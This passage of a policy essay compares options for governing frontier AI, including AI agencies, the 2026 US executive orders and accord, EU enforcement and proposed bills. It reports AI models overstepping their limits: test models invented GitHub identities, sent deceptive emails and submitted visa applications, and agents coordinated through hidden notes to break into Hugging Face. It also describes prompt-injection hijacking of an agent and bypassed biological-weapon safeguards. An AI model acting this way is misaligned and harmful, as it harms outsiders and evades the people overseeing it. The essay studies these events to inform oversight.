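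An AI policy body would be a bad replacement for the sector agencies. It would have to hire its own doctors, pilots and bankers, and much of the law it would need already exists. For example, a bank that refuses customers loans because they are black breaks the law whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) notes that federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's civil rights division, have jointly taken positions on AI within their jurisdictions.

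It makes sense for one body to examine the model and for sector agencies to oversee its uses. They will sometimes disagree about whether the model or its use was at fault. If a hospital retrains a model on its own records and the model then recommends a fatal dose, the developer will blame the retraining and the hospital will blame the original model. Scherer foresaw such disputes and wanted a judge to decide before trial whether the system still matched its certified version and, if not, who had changed it.

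### What governments had chosen by 2026

The European Union comes closest to this division. Under the AI Act, an office within the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most uses. Products such as medical devices also remain under their own safety laws. Spain created a dedicated AI agency for its part, whereas Germany's government chose its telecoms regulator to lead. *Governing AI With Intelligence* (Gasser, 2024) calls the result "a complex oversight structure". A company that sells one product across Europe may have to deal with several parts of it.

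Britain decided in 2023 not to create an AI regulator. It asked existing regulators to apply a common set of principles in their own fields, and set up a central institute that tests frontier models but cannot license them. This resembles Calo's plan more than Altman's.

The United States has relied on its existing agencies under presidents of both parties, with a small testing centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. President Biden's 2023 order gave tasks to agencies across the government while Congress was deadlocked. A bipartisan draft House bill took the same approach in June 2026. It would write existing programmes into law, involve many agencies in governing AI, and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

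Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the 2023 hearing, were still asking congressional leaders for a vote on theirs (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

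## What AI bodies have done since 2023

While Congress debated bills, three public bodies were already working specifically on AI. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, and the European Commission set up its AI Office two months later. All three began before strong AI existed, so their record tests the prediction that an AI body would have nothing to do until then. The events of 2026 test a different prediction, made by Dean Ball and others, that governments will react in time once a danger becomes obvious.

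### Britain's AI Security Institute

When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK's AI Safety Institute, critics said it might slow innovation or duplicate companies' existing work, according to an Eastern Eye article this year. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave it a new team on criminal misuse, according to Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

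The AI Security Institute has no legal powers. Developers voluntarily let it test their models before release, and it cannot delay a launch. But it is well funded. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

In September 2025 OpenAI said the institute's staff had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on ways around the safeguards meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Some of the reports led OpenAI to change its software, and others led it to change how it enforced its rules. OpenAI gains from looking cooperative, but it was also admitting that outsiders had beaten safeguards its own staff had tested, which is fairly good evidence against the complaint about repeated work.

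One of the institute's own tests also caused trouble. In July 2026, two AI models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while the institute was testing their hacking abilities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The models invented identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the testers had deliberately connected the models to the internet and turned off important safeguards.

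People who warn that an early body will do harm usually have bad rules in mind, but this harm came from testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed break-ins by their own models that summer, so the government's testers were not unusually careless. By the end of October the AI Security Institute had tightened the security of its tests and published a study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. The study may help other testers, but the people who received the emails had not agreed to take part in the test.

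### The American centre

The US AI Safety Institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Congress gave it an initial $10 million, much less than its British counterpart gets in a year. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Like the British institute, it cannot compel developers to do anything.

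OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give CAISI early access to their models, and late that year it and the British institute jointly tested one model from each company. According to the consultancy EY, the administration announced agreements with several leading developers on 5 May 2026. President Trump's order on early access to models came four weeks later and made official the early access that CAISI had already arranged.

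CAISI's best-documented success concerns ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The centre's staff found two security flaws that OpenAI's engineers at first thought harmless because of other layers of protection. They then combined the flaws with a trick that makes an AI agent obey text planted by an attacker. The combined attack, which worked about half the time, let the attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

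Finding that attack required people who understood both ordinary computer security and language models. CAISI could not have forced OpenAI to fix the flaw, but there is little need to force a company to fix a flaw that lets attackers hijack its customers. A finding that required the company to delay a product for months or cancel it would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

The centre can also test models without anyone's agreement if the weights are public. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with. The Commerce Department had an obvious interest in making a Chinese rival look bad, but anyone can download the model and try to repeat the test.

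### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created its AI Office before the AI Act received final approval, and planned to give it more than 140 staff. Only one of its five original units dealt with AI safety, while others promoted European research and industry.

The EU's AI Office has much stronger legal powers behind it than the British and American bodies. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and test the model itself. The Commission can order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

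But the Commission could use these enforcement powers only from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began and about two and a half years after the office was created. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of late 2026, the powers have been in force for four months, which is too short a time to judge them. Under another law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed a €120 million fine two years later. At that pace, a case against an AI developer that began in August 2026 would end in August 2028.

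The office had some influence before it could fine anyone. In July 2025 it published a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the act. Those who sign the safety chapter agree to write down how they will manage severe risks, and to report a model's part in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Google signed while warning that the act and the code might slow AI in Europe, which suggests it would not have signed without a law behind the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

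The act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, have gone less well, though drafters had planned them from the beginning. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by more than a year, largely because the technical standards were not ready. The duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added late, took effect on schedule.

All three AI bodies found work within about two years, contrary to the prediction that such a body would be idle. The British and American ones discovered flaws that developers then fixed. Until April 2026, it was harder to judge whether the bodies could do anything in an emergency.

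### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model's hacking skills made it too dangerous to release to the public, and shared it with only about 50 organisations.

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, so other people needed to know whether Anthropic was exaggerating. The British institute had early access and gave the model two kinds of test. One consisted of puzzles in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The other was a simulated attack on a company's network, in 32 steps, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the main results:

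- On the expert puzzles, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. No model had completed any of them before April 2025.
- It finished the whole simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to finish it at all.
- It averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so the result may not hold for a well-guarded company. Still, the institute had confirmed that the model was a real advance over earlier ones.

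It had also underestimated how fast such abilities were growing. In November 2025 it estimated that they doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Two models are not enough to show whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

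### The order of 2 June

The Trump administration had mostly left AI companies alone until May, when it drafted an order asking developers to show the government their most capable models up to 90 days before release. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some people in the industry wanted 14 days. Trump withdrew the draft over fears that a long review would hold American companies back against China, and on 2 June signed a version with a limit of 30 days.

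The order set out a procedure in four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, within 60 days.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else outside the company.
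4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early and use it to strengthen their defences.

The word "may" in the third step matters most. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden quote a clause under which nothing in the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company can therefore refuse without penalty, though the lawyers add that one that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner.

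Trump could be much stricter with his own officials. He gave the Defense Department 30 days to prioritize protecting its networks, and told the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, to issue binding directives to other federal agencies. The Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of essential services would share newly found flaws and distribute fixes. Prosecutors had to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which was already a crime.

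Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that a 30-day head start will protect the country for long. He explains in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, written with Nguyen, that defenders often find a flaw easily but have trouble installing the repair everywhere, especially in school districts and water plants. The head start therefore helps only if defenders use it to make repairs. Researchers have also used models that anyone can download to reproduce the kind of reasoning Mythos used.

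### A rulebook that nobody outside could read

On 4 August, about two months after the order, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies to agree on the details, which it then declined to publish. Nolan described part of the framework, based on accounts from people who knew about it. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but one source said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. A mixed group of officials would do the reviews, rather than a single agency.

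The framework seems not to cover open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most, though an American review before release probably couldn't have stopped a Chinese company from publishing one. Some American developers of open models feared that customers would prefer closed models with the government's approval.

During the review, a company would reportedly have to keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access, which is stricter than most earlier proposals. Developers often use a new model internally for weeks before they sell it, and pre-release reviews usually don't cover that use. But officials also asked for models that were close to launch, so much of the internal use might happen before the review.

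Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, criticised the secrecy, objecting that rules to protect the public do not work if only the companies can read them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours light regulation, also criticised it and called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". They could both be right, because a voluntary scheme can put heavy pressure on a company that depends on the government's goodwill and still do little to reassure anyone else.

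### The September order and accord

Trump signed two more documents on 29 September that are easy to confuse. One was an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The order imposed no safety rule, but it could confuse later laws. If the term officially covers existing software such as spam filters, a legislature cannot use the arrival of super intelligence to trigger new rules.

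The other document was an accord between Trump and six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accord article quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company promised to

- monitor its models during training and use, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to make sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
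- empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- put a committee of independent board members in charge of overseeing all this.

These are sensible duties, much like those of a bank, and the clause about unintended access addresses the summer's break-ins. But the accord is one page long and sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that it lets the developers decide the scope of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*). The vice president, JD Vance, presented the same freedom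 as an advantage and said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

Meta had refused to sign Europe's code the year before but signed this. The European code has fines behind it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. That started a 120-day period in which it has to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The period ends on 12 February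 2027.

The task force's remit is AI itself, but if it disbands after reporting at 120 days, it will be closer to an expert panel than to an AI policy body.

At the first meeting, members agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks on essential services, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of AI models. They did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, took responsibility for building a system through which companies would warn the government of hacks and other failures, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. His department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, so the company may be reluctant to confide in him.

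The force's first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. The force's leaders warned all AI companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they had no penalty to attach to the warning.

On 3 December the force and the six companies agreed on dates for the September promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from a White House statement. By 31 December each company should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting.

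The dates make the promises easier to check, since a journalist can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But they don't establish when the auditor must finish or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" companies must monitor, and that the White House wrote only that the companies "will aim" to meet the commitments.

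### What is binding

At the end of 2026, the rules that can cost a developer money come from California and Brussels.

| Measure | Must developers obey? | Must anyone else? |
|---|---|---|
| June order | No | Federal agencies must improve their defences and build the tests |
| August framework | No | Unclear, since the text is secret |
| September order | No | Federal agencies must use the new term |
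| September accord and December dates | No, the promises carry no penalties | No |
| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | No |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes, with fines of up to 3% of turnover | No |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. California and the EU had arranged for incident reporting before the Super Intelligence Force began designing a system to collect reports.

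The federal government also has powers that the table leaves out. In February it ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in June it blocked foreigners from using two of the company's models, both with immediate effect. So the United States could badly hurt a developer at a few days' notice, but it had no power to require the same developer to submit a model for testing.

### How well the reaction fits the predictions

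Those who predicted that governments would react were right about the speed. Trump signed the June order 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the accord followed 119 days later, so both came within six months of the announcement. Ball had argued that SB 1047's supporters had to believe governments would be indifferent for 6 to 18 months, but there was no such period. The reaction is more impressive because the administration disliked regulation and had revoked its predecessor's AI order.

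People who said that late action would be weak can cite the accord's terms. By 31 December, 268 days after the Mythos announcement, hiring auditors will probably be the main thing the companies have done under the accord. At the British institute's rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, hacking abilities would have grown almost fourfold in that time.

It is less clear that lateness caused the weakness. Trump's officials cut the review from 90 days to 30 because they worried about China and innovation. They would have had the same worries in 2025, so an earlier law from the same government would probably have been weak too. Europe wrote binding duties before Mythos existed, and its rules are stronger, but European governments were also more willing to regulate, and few of the companies affected are European. Comparing the two therefore cannot separate the effect of timing from that of political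 will.

Voluntary terms may also turn out to work. American companies followed the guidelines on genetic engineering in the 1970s even though no law required them to. If all six companies hire demanding auditors, publish the auditors' findings and delay a release because of them, the critics will have been too pessimistic. By early December, no company had faced a decision under the accord about whether to delay a release because of an audit.

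No one has shown that the reaction came in time, either. The country got through the months after April without an AI-driven catastrophe, but one company had withheld its model from the public before any government asked it to. The order, the framework and the accord all depend on companies continuing to behave well, and the next developer with such a model may have less money or be less cautious.

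### How far the response relied on existing staff

Britain could check Anthropic's claims about Mythos quickly because its institute had run the same hacking tests on AI models since 2023 and could compare the results directly, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains in *That Mythos moment*. Even with good staff and the same tests, an institute that opened in April 2026 could not have known at first hand how models performed in April 2025, because nobody can reconstruct a full series of old tests once companies have withdrawn the old models. The institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also published joint advice on how defenders should prepare, according to The Decoder.

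The American case is more mixed. CAISI had its agreements with developers in place before the June order, and its parent, NIST, was among the agencies that had to build the classified test, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported. But Trump let the NSA, which had existed since 1952 and employed far more experts on hacking, decide which models to cover. This supports the view that existing agencies suffice, at least for dangers within one agency's expertise. The NSA would be much less suited to judging whether a model deceives its users or can help make a virus, and it works in secret. Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, told readers of Nolan's newsletter in August that such decisions should be made where people can see and question them.

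Elsewhere the government was short of people. Ferren notes that it had cut its cybersecurity workforce substantially, and suspects that the Treasury got the clearinghouse because it was one of the few places with capacity left. The June order had to include a hiring programme. Vinh Nguyen, Ferren's colleague, warns that if the definition of a covered model is too broad, the reviews will exhaust the few people able to do them. Nguyen also warns that the national security agencies, which were learning the work during the emergency, have no established methods for testing systems whose abilities change with every update.

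The accord moves much of the checking to auditors the companies choose. CAISI's staff are the obvious people to judge those audits, but the December commitments don't give them that role.

Even good testers depend on what developers show them. OpenAI's researchers later traced the July break-in at Hugging Face to early May, when agents working on an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared parts of attacks and divided up the work. An inspector with regular access to OpenAI's internal systems might have noticed the message board in May or June. But the August framework asks companies for models that are nearly ready to launch, and by that stage these agents had been passing notes for weeks.

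## Which decisions fit which level of capability

An inspector who examined models only just before launch would have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents built. An inspector with regular access to the laboratory might have noticed it, but would also have needed the power to stop the work. An AI policy body doesn't need all its powers at once, so each becomes useful at a different time. That time depends on what the body must know, how capable AI must be before there is anything to decide, and what goes wrong if the body acts too early or too late.

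### Powers and levels of capability

Five rough levels of capability are enough to compare the powers:

1. Narrow AI, such as driving software, can do harm only where somebody puts it to work.
2. Shared models run many different products, so a single flaw can appear in all of them.
3. Hazardous models can do serious damage in the wrong hands, or by acting against their developer's wishes. Mythos and the agents that broke into Hugging Face reached this level in 2026.
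4. Self-improving AI does most of the work of developing its own successors.
5. Strong AI can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work.

The table is an original analysis, and no law or study assigns the powers in exactly this way. It leaves out research and advice, which are useful at every level.

| Power | What the body must know | Lowest level with something to decide | If used too early | If used too late |
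|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect reports | Which events matter and who hears of them | Narrow AI | Companies file reports nobody needs | Nobody can tell whether incidents are increasing |
| Set standards | Which precautions work | Shared models | Companies adopt the wrong precautions | Companies have built their products without any |
| Test | Which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them | Shared models | A pass gives false reassurance | An accident is the first evidence of danger |
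| License releases | Which results are good enough to pass | Hazardous models | Harmless products wait and small companies give up | The weights are already public |
| Halt one model | Why this model is dangerous now | Hazardous models | A company loses weeks to a false alarm | The damage is done, or copies have spread |
| Limit the pace of development | How to measure progress, or what drives it | Just below self-improving AI | People wait longer for new medicines | Progress outruns the people checking it |
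| Ban a kind of system | How to recognise the system before it is finished | Any level below the banned system | The ban stops harmless work | Somebody has already built it |

California's lawmakers turned to reporting requirements in SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. In his veto message, which the California State Assembly quotes in its analysis of SB 53, Newsom agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but wanted a law informed by evidence about where AI was heading. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to gather that evidence, since it starts with transparency and leaves other rules for later.

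Halting and licensing become useful at the same level of capability, but licensing takes more knowledge. Officials can halt a model if they have good evidence about that model alone, but to license every model they need a pass mark that will be fair to products they have never seen, and enough staff to apply it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposal for government checks before release, points out that such a requirement is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity to keep up with releases.

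That capacity need not be enormous, because the institute counts only about five frontier laboratories. If each released a model every two months and each review took one team 30 days, the agency would have 30 reviews a year, or 900 team-days of work. Three teams could just about manage that if the releases were spread through the year. The institute adds that with so few laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers.

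A policy body can use one power to learn what it needs for another. It can learn what to test for from incident reports, and where a pass mark might go from several years of test results. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 AI Risk Evaluation Act takes this approach. According to the text on congress.wiki, it would set up a testing programme and give officials 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. The programme would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation. But four such steps, at a year each, would take until 2030, so a government that expects strong AI before then would have to work on several at once.

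### Computing power as a trigger

Lawmakers can avoid some guesses about timing by writing rules that apply once a model crosses a threshold, most commonly the amount of computation used to train it. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26.

For most language models, the number of operations is roughly

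C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so it is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Officials can check the figure against the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. They can also do this before training ends, which no test of the finished model allows.

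Computing power is only a proxy for ability, and better methods, such as letting a finished model compute for longer, keep changing the relation between the two. Suppose new methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations this year would take about 7 × 10^25 next year, and a developer could reach it without triggering California's law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, so the size of any one model may be a poor guide to what the system can do.

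Meanwhile, the largest developers use more computing power every year, so a fixed threshold starts to cover models that are far behind the frontier. A regulator may therefore need to raise the threshold to exempt harmless models, or lower it to cover dangerous ones. The European Commission can do either, and can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have the regulator review the 10^26 threshold at least every two years, taking account of more efficient methods, but would allow it only to raise the threshold. More efficient methods, however, are mainly a reason to lower it. The sponsors presumably wanted to stop an agency from extending its own reach to small companies. But if a dangerous ability became cheap, officials would have to wait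 for Congress to lower the threshold.

The bill adds spending, the measure Dean Ball prefers. Its heavier duties would fall on companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and its heaviest on those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. These thresholds protect start-ups well, but they also exempt a small company with a dangerous model from most of the bill. Any developer above 10^26 operations would still have to report serious incidents and could receive an emergency order.

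### Tests, dates and expiry clauses

A test of what a model can do comes closer to measuring the actual danger, but chance can still make the result wrong. Suppose a model needs a licence once it succeeds in at least half its attempts at a simulated cyberattack, and the testers have time for ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% would reach the threshold by chance in 37% of such tests, while one with a true rate of 60% would fall short of it in 17%. With 100 attempts, these errors fall to about 3% and 2%. An official who wants a precise threshold therefore needs long tests.

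More attempts would not help if a developer trained its model to do badly, or if people disagreed about what to count. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* gives an example of such a disagreement. Under Meta's safety policy, a model met the high-risk threshold for precautions only if it had every ability needed for an attack, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act when it had only some. The same model could be classed as dangerous at one company but not at another. A public body could at least make everyone use the same definition.

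Computing power and test results work better together than separately. Officials can use computing power or spending to decide which models to test, and the results to decide what happens to those models. A mistake in choosing which models to test then leads to an unnecessary or missed test rather than a wrongly banned product.

Dates are attractive because they need no measurement, companies can plan for them, and nobody can manipulate them. But a legislator who picks a date is also forecasting how fast capabilities will grow. For instance, the 32-fold growth in time horizons over 18 months would be only about sixfold if the doubling time stretched to seven months.

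Expiry clauses limit the harm a mistaken rule can do. Under the bipartisan draft bill of June 2026, for example, the states would have regained their powers over AI development after three years unless Congress acted. But an expiry clause can also let a useful rule lapse because of an unrelated dispute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without risking antitrust suits. Its long-term renewal stalled, partly because some politicians objected to the cybersecurity agency CISA.

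### Four American bills

As of early December 2026, members of Congress have proposed bills that use nearly every power in the table, but none has passed. Any that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

| Bill | Strongest power | Who would examine models | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Halt a dangerous model | Licensed private verifiers | Introduced in July, since revised |
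| MONITOR Act | Approve each advanced model before release | Independent verifiers | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Set safety standards, block releases and limit the pace of development | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed precursor traits | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would oversee AI | Introduced in September |

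*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three. All would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, including those in California's SB 53.

FRONTIER would leave the content of safety rules largely to developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), large developers would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. The regulator would set minimum requirements for the plan but no binding standard for the model. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* treats FRONTIER as a bill about visibility that also includes an emergency power.

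The largest developers would also hire a private verifier to judge whether the expected benefits of their models outweigh the catastrophic risks. This test is lenient for profitable products. On a plain reading, a model with $50 billion in expected benefits would pass even if it had a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, because the expected damage is only $10 billion. Most of the benefits might go to the company and its customers, while strangers bore the damage. The bill does have one clever safeguard against outdated expertise, since a verifier would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

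The emergency power is much more detailed, and would work like this:

1. The commerce secretary decides, on preliminary evidence, that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and orders the company to stop or restrict it. The company first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to rule, and has to show that the evidence is good enough.
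3. The order lapses after 45 days unless the secretary replaces it with a final one, which lasts 90 days. To renew a final order, the secretary must make a new finding based on the facts at the time.

If both sides used all their time, the ruling would come on day 40, leaving officials five days to issue the final order. They could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. These short deadlines protect companies from an official who halts a model and then leaves the case unresolved, but an understaffed office could easily miss one. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the July text created the responsible office in a single line among the definitions, yet gave it a long list of regulations to write, most of them due within 180 days.

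MONITOR goes further and would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the bill on 3 December. Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and argued that only a law could make every company accept them. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current reviews. The June order left open whether a company could decline a review, and under MONITOR no company could.

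SAFE AI would use the most powers. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before anyone, including the developer's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable if a model did something unintended to a third party, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Her co-sponsor Don Beyer was still asking experts for advice on the text.

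It also comes closest to what campaigners asked for. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to let the government set binding standards, require independent tests before both internal and public use, and leave states free to go further.

Its weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long. If it were signed in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but would not yet have the inspectors best placed to say which model to halt, and would have to rely on CAISI's voluntary tests or on news of an accident. Eighteen months may be a fair estimate of the time needed to hire evaluators and write standards, but a duty to report incidents requires neither and could begin in the first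 month.

### Limiting the pace of development

SAFE AI would also let CAISI impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limit what developers put into building frontier models, or require a certain amount of human oversight. Officials could use these powers to forbid fully automated AI research. The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one faster than people can check it.

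In July, employees of the leading AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" automated AI development. More than 1,300 signed, including chief executives, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill written in response, would have CAISI track how much AI research AI systems do on their own. Tracking is a good example of a weak power that prepares for a strong one, because self-improvement has to be measured before anyone can limit it sensibly.

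*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in one country or worldwide build AI above a specified level of capability. If a regulator used pacing to hold METR's time horizons to one doubling a year, the hundredfold growth that now takes two years would take more than six and a half.

A regulator might find it easier to limit how fast models' abilities grow than to limit ability itself, since a measurement error that affects every model equally cancels out. But measuring growth requires several models, and a large jump would show up only after the developer had trained the model that made it. Limits on inputs, such as the computing power a company may use for research, work in advance, but they become looser every time someone finds a more efficient method.

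Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. He expects governments to try it soon anyway, probably after a scare, and to choose a bad version unless someone has worked out a better one. This is a stronger reason for early work than most because he thinks it is too soon for comprehensive AI regulation.

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation, including what the industry newsletter writer Michael Parekh calls a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this limit to itself. A company that is ahead has an interest in a limit that also binds its rivals, but it gives up some of its lead by adopting one first.

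The usual objection to slowing American AI progress is that China would catch up. Lifland and colleagues answer that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they learn from the outputs of American models and might steal the methods. They are probably right that Chinese companies would slow down, but how much is much less certain. A country that does its own research would slow down less than one that mostly copies.

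### Banning a system before anyone builds it

The strongest claim for early action is that a rule against building a system cannot be useful once the system exists. If this is true, a policy body that waits for strong AI gives up the power to prevent it from being built.

A ban can work even after some countries have a weapon, if each new weapon takes another factory and another decade to build. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the treaty still helped keep down the number of countries that have them, which is nine today.

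It works much worse for software, since a ban can do little once somebody has published a model's weights. If the developer has kept them private, a late ban could still stop rivals from building the same thing. But a late ban would be useless against a system that can resist being switched off, which is what most worries supporters of a ban, because the first such system might cause the catastrophe on its own. The claim therefore holds for systems that spread freely or that people cannot control, which may or may not include the first strong AI.

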